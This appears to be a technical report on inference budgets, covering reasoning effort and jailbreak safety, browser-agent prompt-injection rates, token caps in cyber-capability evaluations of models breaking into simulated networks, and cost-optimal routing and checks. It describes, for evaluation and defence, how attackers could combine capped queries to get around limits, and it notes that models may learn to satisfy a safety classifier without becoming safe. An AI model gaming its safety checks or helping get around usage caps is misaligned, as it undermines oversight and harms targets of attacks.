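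These findings can be consistent with those of Ri and colleagues, because a model may settle its response to an explicit request almost immediately, whereas here it must first work out what the request is. But both effort comparisons used GPT-OSS models, and GPT-OSS-20B is the model that also refused more harmless prompts when it reasoned for longer. The effort comparisons covered only harmful goals, so they cannot show whether higher effort improved the models' judgement or just made them more likely to refuse. An operator should therefore run the same comparison on harmless long documents before paying for higher effort.

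### Shorter reasoning and less precise weights

An operator can also save computation without changing the token budget by using quantization, which stores the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits each. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Argonne National Laboratory tested quantization together with limits on reasoning length. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters to reason for a requested number of tokens, then tested them on 60 jailbreak prompts at requested lengths from 512 to 3,600 tokens.

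Safe responses became more common as the reasoning got longer. At 512 tokens, reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4 cut the share of safe responses from 40% to 10%. Reducing them to 8 bits lowered it by 3 to 7 percentage points.

The models gave one response to each prompt, so the fall from 40% to 10% is a fall from 24 safe responses to 6. That is too large to be chance, but the loss with 8-bit weights is about two to four safe responses and could easily be chance.

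A bigger problem is that the researchers scored the responses with Llama-Guard-3, the same automated classifier they had used to reward safe responses during training. The models may have learned to produce responses that the classifier rates as safe without becoming equally safe by other standards. The study gives good reason to repeat safety tests after changing the precision of a model's weights, but its models are too small to provide a basis for estimating the loss in a large commercial model.

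Balaji and colleagues also argue that an 8-bit model can make up for lost accuracy by using the time it saves to reason longer. One of their safety results is evidence against this. The 8-bit version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 19.1 seconds to reason for 2,048 tokens and scored slightly lower than the 16-bit version did with 1,024 tokens in 14.9 seconds.

### Reasoning on and off in newer commercial models

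Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 compares attacks on a browser agent with reasoning on and off. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, 31.5% of attempts succeeded with reasoning on and no safeguards. With safeguards, 0.5% succeeded when reasoning was on and none when it was off, across 129 test environments.

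This half-point gap is in the opposite direction to OpenAI's result for o1, but it could come from a handful of attempts. The safeguards reduced the success rate by 31 points, so for this system, checking that they are running matters far more than whether it uses reasoning.

Anthropic's next model, Opus 5, did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, the result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. An operator who plans to run Opus 5 at `low` should repeat these tests at that level, with the safeguards and tools the deployed system will use.

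## Budgets in tests for dangerous capabilities

If a test for dangerous capabilities stops too early, it can miss an ability the model has, and a developer who relies on the result may release the model with too few safeguards.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how large the budget may need to be. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and both models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had kept the 50-million-token limit from its shorter hacking tasks, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes as failures.

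### Longer tasks run out of tokens first

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular tested recent models on their private hacking tasks with unusually large budgets of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. In a suite of 71 tasks, the number in AISI's later benchmark study, that would be about six tasks that a tester with a 10-million-token cap would have listed as beyond the models.

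In July, AISI offered an explanation based on 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. It compared the time a skilled human would need for each task with the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to complete it, and found that longer tasks took more tokens. A one-minute task took roughly thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions.

AISI also describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. If the token count rose as that power of human time, an hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. A one-minute task that took 5,000 tokens would then imply at most 300,000 for the hour-long task, not millions. The examples fit better if human time rises as that power of the token count. With an exponent of 0.7, the hour-long task would then need about 350 times as many tokens.

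A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. At that rate, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would cover less than two hours. One test is weak evidence for a general rate, but testers can use this calculation to check roughly whether a cap is plausible for a task.

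A model that uses many tokens on a long task is not necessarily using them inefficiently. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) points out that bigger tasks take more work from humans too. He distinguishes this from cases where a model spends more relative to the cost of a human doing the same task. Testers therefore have a reason to set each task's cap according to its length, since a single cap across the suite could be generous for a ten-minute task and far too small for a 20-hour one.

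### How the cap changes the time horizon

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled human would take. AISI's preferred measure is the 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model has an 80% chance of success. AISI estimates it by fitting a logistic curve, which in its standard form is:

P(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ h))

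Here P(h) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human h hours, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the results. Setting P(h) to 0.8 gives log₂ h = (a − ln 4)/b. If a is 3.4 and b is 1, the 80% horizon is about 4 hours, while the 50% horizon is about 10.6 hours. AISI's March post defines the horizon at 50% and its July post at 80%, so the two posts' horizons are not interchangeable.

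The cap affects the horizon by changing which runs count as successes. A run that succeeds after 6 million tokens is a success at a cap of 50 million and a failure at 2.5 million. AISI gives these estimates for hacking tasks:

| | 2.5M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The frontier in July 2026 | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

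At the frontier, twenty times the tokens gave a horizon about seven times as long.

The cap also affects how fast models seem to be improving. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported AISI's estimate that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. For models released in the year to July, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months, though this is only an illustration because the two estimates cover different periods. A government that plans its defences around the slower trend could have much less time than it expects.

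The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the tasks were too short to test it. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. AISI also said in May that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The July estimates come from a fit with a statistical penalty, which gives a finite horizon even when a model passes nearly every task, but that horizon then depends partly on the penalty.

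The 2-hour estimate could also be too low because AISI took it from runs with a larger allowance, and an agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might work faster and solve more. The true difference in results between the two budgets could then be smaller than sevenfold. Greenblatt raises this objection to similar curves from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on long tasks.

AISI lists further limits. Its March results cover only hacking, and METR's results suggest that some software tasks may not benefit as much from large budgets. AISI could not fully separate the model's effect from the harness's, and its samples were too small to give precise success rates. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

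These tests also do not predict success against a real organisation. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team responding to the attack, and a router misconfiguration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking to measure their ability, so a user of the public versions should get less help.

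### What long runs cost

AISI reports that runs at its 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 per run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 per model. Irregular's runs cost from less than $1 on easier tasks to almost $100 on a few of the hardest. Zero Energy costs more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429 and took 42.6 hours.

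Repeating such tests on several versions of a model, with different harnesses, multiplies the cost, but a company that trains frontier models can afford it. Time is likely to be the harder constraint. Extra hardware allows more runs at once, but most steps within a run have to wait for earlier ones. AISI cites a test in which a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild existing software. At the speed and price of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a run of that length would take almost nine days and cost about $2,300. If the release date arrives before the runs finish, the developer has no result for the longest tasks. It should report those runs as unfinished, because counting them as failures would understate the risk.

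An attacker may pay much less with some models than with others. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $1,000 would buy 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro. But a cheaper model may also be less capable. On The Last Ones, AISI found that V4-Pro did not get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

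Irregular proposes comparing budgets by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget, almost every attempt fails, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that will never succeed. AISI suggests choosing a test budget by looking for the point where cost per success is lowest.

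That point shows what an attacker might find most economical, but a test limited to it can miss abilities. Suppose that with a cap of 5 million tokens, ten attempts cost $1 each and four succeed, so each success costs $2.50. With a cap of 50 million, the same four succeed for $1 each, three more succeed for $6 each, and the last three fail at $10 each. The success rate rises from 40% to 70%, and the cost per success rises to $7.43. A tester who chose the smaller budget would report 40%. On a task that models solve only late in a run, the tester might report that they cannot solve it, even though an attacker could easily afford $7.43 or much more for a single success.

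### When a failed test counts as evidence

A defensible test starts from the resources of the attacker the developer is worried about. These are best set in money and then converted to tokens, since prices differ so much between models. An attacker with $10,000 could afford 59 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, a test of ten runs would see no successes 60% of the time, but an attacker making 59 runs would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The test therefore needs enough runs, and enough tokens in each run, to represent that attacker.

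An attacker's budget also buys more over time. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the cost of reaching a given score on a general AI index falls by a median factor of 73 a year. The estimate is 27 with a different average that excludes one outlying group of results. Much of the decline comes from newer models that do the same work for less money, so the estimate does not describe how the price of a single model changes. But a developer who judges an ability safe because it costs $100,000 to use should set a date to check the price again.

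The tester then runs the tasks at several budgets, up to at least what the attacker could afford. Small budgets are still useful because they show what attackers with less money could do, as McFadyen and colleagues point out. The tester does a separate run at each budget and tells the model its budget, which meets Greenblatt's objection.

If the curve has levelled off at the largest budget, the tester still has to find out why. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest and newest of five models, Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both stopped improving before the 100-million-token cap. Sonnet 4.5 appears to have reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. An agent may also stop working before its budget runs out. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR staff, joelbkr describes a test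 that gave agents ten hours to improve a language model. Sonnet 4.5 and some GPT-5 models stopped after an average of two to four hours, although longer runs tended to score better.

| Result at the largest budget | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|
| Success still rising | The score is a lower bound, so the tester should raise the budget or assume the model can do more |
| Flat and low, with most runs using all their tokens | Fairly good evidence that the model lacks the ability with this harness |
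| Flat and low, with most runs stopping early | The model or harness did not use the budget, so the tester should prompt it to continue or change the harness |
| Flat and close to 100% | The tasks are too easy to show the limit of the ability |

AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether the difficulty of the hardest tasks a model can solve has stopped rising as the budget grows. This is safer than checking only the average score, because one newly solved task barely changes the average but may be the most dangerous task in the set.

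A report on a dangerous-capability test should state the token cap, the number of runs, how they ended and whether the success rate was still rising as the budget approached the cap. If a model fails to break into a network, for example, the report should say "no success in 20 runs of up to 100 million tokens, 15 of which used the full budget". "The model cannot break into this network" is too strong a conclusion from a failed test.

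AISI gave each model ten attempts at The Last Ones, which is enough for only a rough estimate of the success rate. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. The 95% confidence intervals are 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5, so ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better. But for a safety decision, the exact rate may matter less than the fact that both models completed the attack.

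### Predicting long runs from short ones

If testers could predict the results of long runs from short ones, they could avoid much of the cost. AISI is developing methods for this, but evidence from other kinds of agents suggests that it will be hard.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested forecasts of the progress of agents doing AI research, measured as the best score so far. Forecasters saw the first 5% to 20% of a run and predicted the rest. Across 47 test tasks, neither the language models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 nor LC-PFN, a model built to extrapolate progress curves, did better than a simple rule that assumed no further improvement. Progress came in jumps separated by long flat stretches, and the language models predicted gains that did not happen.

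Assuming no further improvement may give the smallest average error, but it is the wrong default for a dangerous capability. It means recording an ability as absent whenever the model has not yet shown it. An attack that succeeds only after 40 million tokens would look like a flat stretch in performance for most of the run.

The forecaster was better at ranking tasks by how much room for improvement remained when it saw several short runs of the same task together. Its score for this ranking rose from 0.42 with two runs to 0.63 with eight. A tester with a limited budget could use short runs to decide which tasks to give the longest runs. The ranking cannot show that the remaining tasks are safe, so some of them, chosen at random, should also get long runs.

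The tester can also save money by choosing between longer runs and more runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested agents on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It scored them with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Results improved throughout this range, but at most in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, and the gains were smaller at the largest budgets.

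Separate attempts provide a useful comparison because their gain is predictable. If one group contains ten times as many equally good attempts as another, the best attempt overall has ten chances in eleven of being in the larger group. Those odds of ten to one always correspond to a gain of 400 points. Lengthening a run is therefore the better use of tokens until it gains fewer than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, after which separate runs are better. METR's staff observed something similar in their own machine-learning tasks, where many short attempts can reproduce the gains of a longer effort because the agent can see its score and keep the best result.

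On some tasks, many short attempts cannot replace one long run. If completing The Last Ones takes at least 30 million tokens, a hundred separate attempts of 10 million tokens each will all fail.

On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so equal gains required larger and larger increases in budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, and if the trend continued, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens. A developer can reasonably decline to test that far if no plausible attacker would use that many tokens, but it should give that reason instead of claiming that the model has reached its limit.

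### Rules based on training and a proposal for declaring budgets

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need close attention. The EU AI Act applies additional duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, required reports above 10²⁶. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that such thresholds become less useful if users can improve a model's results by using more compute when they run it. He also notes that someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon may need high performance on only a few tasks. Such a person can spend more per task than an ordinary business could afford across all its work.

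Ruiloba Portilla finds a limit to this substitution. In his data, scores on general benchmarks eventually levelled off as models used more tokens, and models trained with more compute scored higher at the same token count. To reach 70% on GPQA, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations used 111,300 tokens, while the best trained with about 10²⁴ used 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. (His post gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.) The comparison does not cover hacking, and other differences between the models may have affected it.

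If a similar ratio held for a dangerous task, a model trained with a tenth of the threshold computation could match a model trained at the threshold if the user paid for 14 times as many tokens. That would be expensive for a service answering millions of questions, but a trivial expense for someone who needed only five answers.

*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes that developers make an "Inference Budget Declaration" stating the largest reasoning budget a user can set for each call to the model. Developers would back the declaration with signed technical specifications and logs that auditors can check. They would also have to run dangerous-capability tests at the largest budget available in deployment. The poster suggests that both rules could become technical annexes to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose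 AI.

The testing rule addresses a real problem, because a result at one inference-compute limit does not establish what a system can do at a higher one. Under the rule, a developer who raises the limit after release would have to test again.

The declaration is weaker because it applies to each call rather than to the whole task. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that one agent task can involve hundreds of calls. A developer could truthfully declare a maximum of 64,000 reasoning tokens per call, while an agent making 500 calls could use up to 32 million tokens. A safety test that stopped after 20 calls would use at most 1.28 million tokens and still comply with the declared limit. A useful declaration would also have to state the most tokens, calls and parallel attempts available to one user on one task, and the test would have to use all of them.

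He also argues that agents' total inference compute can far exceed the compute used to train the model. This can be true of a whole service, but a single dangerous task uses far less compute than training did. By a common approximation, training takes about six operations per parameter for every training token, and running the model takes about two for every token it processes. Inference therefore matches training only after the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 30 trillion, or 30,000 runs of 1 billion tokens each. Adding one attack's compute to the training total would make almost no difference to whether a model crossed a legal threshold, so regulators would have to ask about test budgets directly.

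The proposal works best for models that users reach through the developer's own service. For open models, which users can run with any budget, Caparelli Piochi asks only for disclosure in the documentation. Because open models have no maximum budget in deployment for tests to match, testers have to estimate how much compute an attacker could afford.

### Whether a cap on each query lowers the risk

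If a dangerous ability appears only at 30 million tokens and the public service allows 50,000 per query, the developer can use that gap to justify a lower risk rating only if users cannot combine queries to do the same work.

Agents already work by combining queries. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, each call was limited to 16,000 reasoning tokens, but agents spent millions of tokens on a task because the harness passed the work from one call to the next. An attacker can write a similar harness. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. At 50,000 tokens per query, using that many would take about 1,460 queries, or roughly a day at one query per minute.

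The cap would probably still make the attack harder. With only 50,000 tokens for both reading and writing, the harness would have to summarise the history often, and a summary might omit a detail that matters later. Some problems may also need more continuous reasoning than one query allows. How much the cap protects depends on the task and the attacker's harness, so the developer has to measure it.

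An attacker can also use the queries for separate attempts. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Someone limited to 2 million tokens per attempt could make 25 attempts with 50 million tokens. If every task had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 72%, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. If instead the model always solved 5% of the tasks and never solved the others, repeating attempts would add nothing. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so the developer needs results for each task. Attackers also need to recognise a success, which is easy when they gain access to a computer but much harder when the answer is a recipe for a weapon.

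A developer that cites a compute cap as evidence of lower risk should let testers attack the service with the cap in place. Testing single queries is not enough to support a lower risk rating. The testers should be able to send as many queries as a determined user could, including through several accounts, and to build their own harness. If they fail at tasks the same model can do without the cap, the result supports a lower risk rating for that service at that limit.

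A limit on each user's total spending offers more protection than a limit on each query, if the company can stop one person from opening many accounts. Even then, the lower rating applies only while the limit is in force. If someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, whoever runs the model can remove the limit.

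## Choosing a budget when errors are costly

Once an operator has measured how accuracy changes with the budget, the best budget is the one that minimises the cost of computation plus the expected loss from errors.

### A formula for the budget

Let B be the number of tokens spent on a query, c the price per token, L the loss from one error and e(B) the chance of an error. The expected total cost of a query is:

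T(B) = cB + L × e(B)

Suppose the chance of an error falls by k each time the budget grows tenfold, so that e(B) = a − k log₁₀ B, where a is a constant that sets the height of the curve. The slope of log₁₀ B is 1/(B ln 10), so one more token costs c and lowers the expected loss by Lk/(B ln 10). That saving shrinks as B grows. The operator should keep buying tokens until the saving equals the price:

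c = Lk/(B ln 10), which gives B* = Lk/(c ln 10)

The table assumes, for illustration, that k = 0.05, so the error rate falls by five percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, and that tokens cost $10 per million.

| Loss per error | Best budget (tokens) | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2,170 | $0.02 |
| $100 | 217,000 | $2.17 |
| $10,000 | 21.7 million | $217 |

The best amount to spend, cB*, equals Lk/ln 10, or about 2.2% of the loss L when k is 0.05. This amount does not depend on the price of tokens, so if a provider halves its price, the operator should spend the same money and buy twice as many tokens.

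The budget does not have to be exact. With a $100 loss, spending twice the best amount adds $0.67 to the expected total cost, and spending half adds $0.42. But spending ten times the best amount adds $14.54, and spending a tenth adds $3.05.

Waiting time can change the best budget far more. Sun and colleagues value a user's time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a million tokens take 2.8 hours, so waiting adds about $93 to their $10 price. With a $100 loss, the best budget then falls from 217,000 tokens, which would take 36 minutes, to about 21,000, which take three and a half minutes. The waiting cost applies only if someone sits idle until the answer arrives.

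### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that errors fall steadily as the budget grows, which is often untrue for very small and very large budgets. A limit of 2,170 tokens may cut off many responses before the answer. A budget of 21.7 million tokens is four tenfold increases above that, so the formula implies that the error rate has fallen by 20 percentage points. If the error rate was 15% at 2,170 tokens, it would have to be below zero at 21.7 million.

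A budget of 21.7 million tokens is also probably larger than any the operator has tested, so a different safeguard is likely to be a better purchase. Suppose the system errs on 10% of queries at 217,000 tokens. Raising the budget to 21.7 million costs another $215 per query and prevents at most $1,000 of expected loss, which would require the error rate to keep falling to zero. A pharmacist who charges $20 to review an answer and catches half the errors prevents $500 of expected loss.

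The value of k must also be the one for the error that causes the loss. If dangerous medical answers are just as common with a larger budget, k is zero for them, and the loss they cause does not justify any extra tokens. If a larger budget reduces several kinds of error, the operator should multiply the loss from each kind by its own k and add the results.

B counts the tokens the model uses, not the cap.

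If nobody can credibly estimate the monetary cost of the worst error, the operator can set a maximum acceptable error rate and choose the smallest compute budget that meets it in testing.

### Putting a price on an error

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, minimise the same sum, with added prices for waiting and for declining to answer. They also work out the price of a diagnostic error from malpractice data. They assume a payout of $500,000, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, a genuine error behind two-thirds of lawsuits, and errors in 1% of diagnoses:

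$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) = $333

With k = 0.05, that price would justify spending $7.23 per diagnosis. However, the price measures the doctor's legal liability, not the harm to patients. On these figures, only about one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, and the price leaves out the harm to patients who did not sue. A hospital that used it would probably spend too little on accuracy.

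A rough estimate of what an error costs is sometimes enough to choose a budget. On 500 difficult mathematics questions, Zellinger and Thomson found that reasoning models were worth their higher cost once an error cost more than $0.20, ignoring waiting time, though the paper's abstract gives $0.01. Most safety-relevant errors cost far more than either amount, but the result covers only mathematics and models available in 2025.

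### Routing by difficulty or by stakes

A fixed budget is the easiest to test, because every query gets the same treatment and the measured error rate applies directly. But it uses as much compute on easy questions as on hard ones. Routing assigns each query a model or an effort level before any work starts, usually based on the query's predicted difficulty.

Without training, models are poor at predicting how much effort a task needs. Sun and colleagues showed each model a task and asked it to choose the lowest effort level at which it expected to succeed. This gave no consistent advantage over assigning levels at random. In one comparison on SWE-Bench Pro, Kimi K3 solved 79.5% of tasks either way, and letting it choose its own level cost 3.1% less.

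Training may help a model match the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of a problem. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a model that learned to choose between no reasoning, a short reasoning trace and a long one. On a set of mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, it skipped reasoning on most of the easiest problems and used long traces for most of the hardest, although it had not seen the grades in training.

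But more reasoning does not always help on the hardest questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou et al., 2026) compared the length of reasoning with accuracy on mathematics problems for three small Qwen3 models. Length mattered mainly on problems that a model solved in 25% to 75% of its attempts. Accuracy was high on easier problems at almost any length, and it stayed low on harder ones. A router that assigns its longest budgets to the hardest problems would therefore waste many of those budgets.

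A single k averages over this variation. Suppose k is 0.15 for a third of the questions and zero for the rest, which averages 0.05. With a $100 loss, the formula gives 651,000 tokens to each question in that third and almost none to the others. This spends the same on average as giving every question 217,000 tokens, but the overall error rate is 2.4 points lower. A router would achieve that lower rate only if it could recognise which questions benefit from more tokens.

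Predicted difficulty also doesn't measure the harm a mistake could do. How much paracetamol a toddler can take is an easy question, but a wrong answer could seriously harm the child. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends considering the stakes separately and reports that most production systems do this with a fixed rule. The rule sends certain kinds of query, such as medical, legal, financial or security questions, to the strongest available model, whatever the difficulty estimate. This fits the formula, in which the best budget is proportional to the loss. But the rule works only if the software recognises what kind of query it has received, and a medical filter may miss a parent's question such as "can she have two of the pink ones?"

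### Voting among several attempts

Sampling several answers in parallel and taking a vote requires no difficulty estimate or outside check. Compute use rises in proportion to the number of attempts, but accuracy often stops improving early. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed up to 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, at each of 128 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was right on 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only about 43%.

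The attempts came from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which found that correct answers to many problems appeared only rarely. A vote discards those answers. Wind and colleagues' radiology test had a similar result, because the models mostly repeated their errors across attempts.

Adding a different model helps less than expected because models tend to fail on the same questions. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was mixed with Google's Gemma-7B, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt rose by 1.6 percentage points, rather than the 5 points that independent failures would have produced.

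Voting also works only when software can compare the answers, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters. Ten differently worded paragraphs of medical advice have no obvious majority.

### Laddering

Laddering uses the result of a low-effort attempt, so it does not need to predict difficulty. Sun and colleagues tested a two-step version in which the model tries each task at its lowest effort level and, if a check rejects the answer, makes one fresh attempt at its highest. The operator then pays for both attempts.

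Across eight models, the median saving over always using the highest level was 25.3% on the AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, all eight models solved more tasks, but only four cost less. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%, whereas DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost rose by 88.3%.

Laddering never solved fewer tasks than the highest effort level in this test, but the test's design guaranteed that result. Sun and colleagues reconstructed the ladder from existing runs and used the benchmarks' own grading as the check, so the ladder got credit for every task solved at either level. A deployed system has no such grader, and its check will sometimes pass a wrong answer.

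The ladder also had two chances at each task, while fixed high effort had one. To separate the effect of the extra chance from the effect of effort, Sun and colleagues used the published DeepSWE programming results to compare three ways of making up to two attempts, with the second made only if the first failed. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the extra cost of starting at high effort divided by the extra share of tasks solved.

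| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high | Extra cost per additional task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) | $9.30 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) | $16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) | $73 |
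| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) | $127 |

For GLM-5.2, "low" in the table means the `high` reasoning level, the lowest that Sun and colleagues tested, and "high" means `max`. An operator who loses more than $73 when Sol fails a task should start at high effort, even though laddering is cheaper.

Laddering also gains little on routine work. *Low-effort-first reasoning* (Alfred and Bob, 2026), a company blog post, reports a trial on 17 short tasks. Laddering cost 29% less than high effort and passed the same 16 tasks, but a fixed low level also passed those 16 and cost even less. The sample is too small to show that low effort is safe, but it shows that operators should compare a ladder with cheaper fixed settings as well as the most expensive one.

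### A worked ladder

Suppose low effort costs $0.10 and is right 80% of the time. High effort costs $0.50 and corrects 60% of the answers that low effort got wrong. A check passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones. If the check rejects both attempts, the query goes to a person.

Out of 1,000 queries, low effort gets 800 right and 200 wrong. The check passes 20 of the wrong answers and sends 180 queries to high effort, which gets 108 right and 72 wrong. The check then passes about 7 of those 72, and the other 65 go to a person. In total, 90.8% of the queries get a right answer, 2.7% get a wrong answer that nobody notices, and 6.5% go to a person. The average computing cost per query is $0.10 + 0.18 × $0.50 = $0.19.

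Real checks are often worse. Iyengar collected error rates for several. Of GPT-4o's wrong programs, 31% passed the original tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. On mathematics problems, language models acting as judges accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of right ones. The table applies these rates to the same ladder, assuming that high effort is right on every question low effort gets right and that the check's mistakes on the two attempts are independent.

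| Check | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Computing cost | Right | Wrong, unnoticed | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 0% | $0.19 | 90.8% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Too strict | 10% | 10% | $0.23 | 88.9% | 2.7% | 8.4% |
| Incomplete software tests | 31% | 0% | $0.17 | 88.3% | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Language-model judge | 50.7% | 6.9% | $0.18 | 85.1% | 12.1% | 2.7% |

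The judge lets through more than four times as many wrong answers as the original check, yet the system costs slightly less to run and sends fewer queries to a person. An operator who watched only spending and workload would think the system had improved. Rejecting right answers wastes money and reviewers' time but does not let more errors through. Rejections probably deserve attention too, since most of the defects Liu and colleagues found when they audited their grading programs caused correct work to be rejected.

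Asking more judges may not help. A third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote of nine judge calls accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, slightly more than a single call did. On GPQA, the majority vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call, so the operator has to test whether more calls help on the task at hand.

Adding more steps to the ladder also gives wrong answers more chances to pass. If a system retries until an answer passes, the chance that the delivered answer is right is:

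pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The chance that an answer that passes the check is right is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), where p is the chance that each attempt is right, and t and f are the shares of right and wrong answers that pass. With the original check, this chance is 98% for a question the model gets right 80% of the time, but 53% for one it gets right 10% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that when wrong programs that pass the tests are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten, even if computation is free. It can be zero for weak models when the penalty is large.

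### Which method costs least

To compare whole systems using the same illustrative numbers, suppose an unnoticed error costs $100 and a person charges $20 to handle a query and makes no mistakes. High effort is right 92% of the time if we again assume that it correctly answers every query that low effort does.

| Method | Computing cost | Wrong, unnoticed | Sent to a person | Expected total cost |
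|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort, no check | $0.10 | 20% | 0% | $20.10 |
| A person handles everything | $0 | 0% | 100% | $20.00 |
| High effort, no check | $0.50 | 8% | 0% | $8.50 |
| Low effort, check, then a person | $0.10 | 2% | 18% | $5.70 |
| Ladder, then a person | $0.19 | 2.7% | 6.5% | $4.21 |
| High effort, check, then a person | $0.50 | 0.8% | 7.2% | $2.74 |

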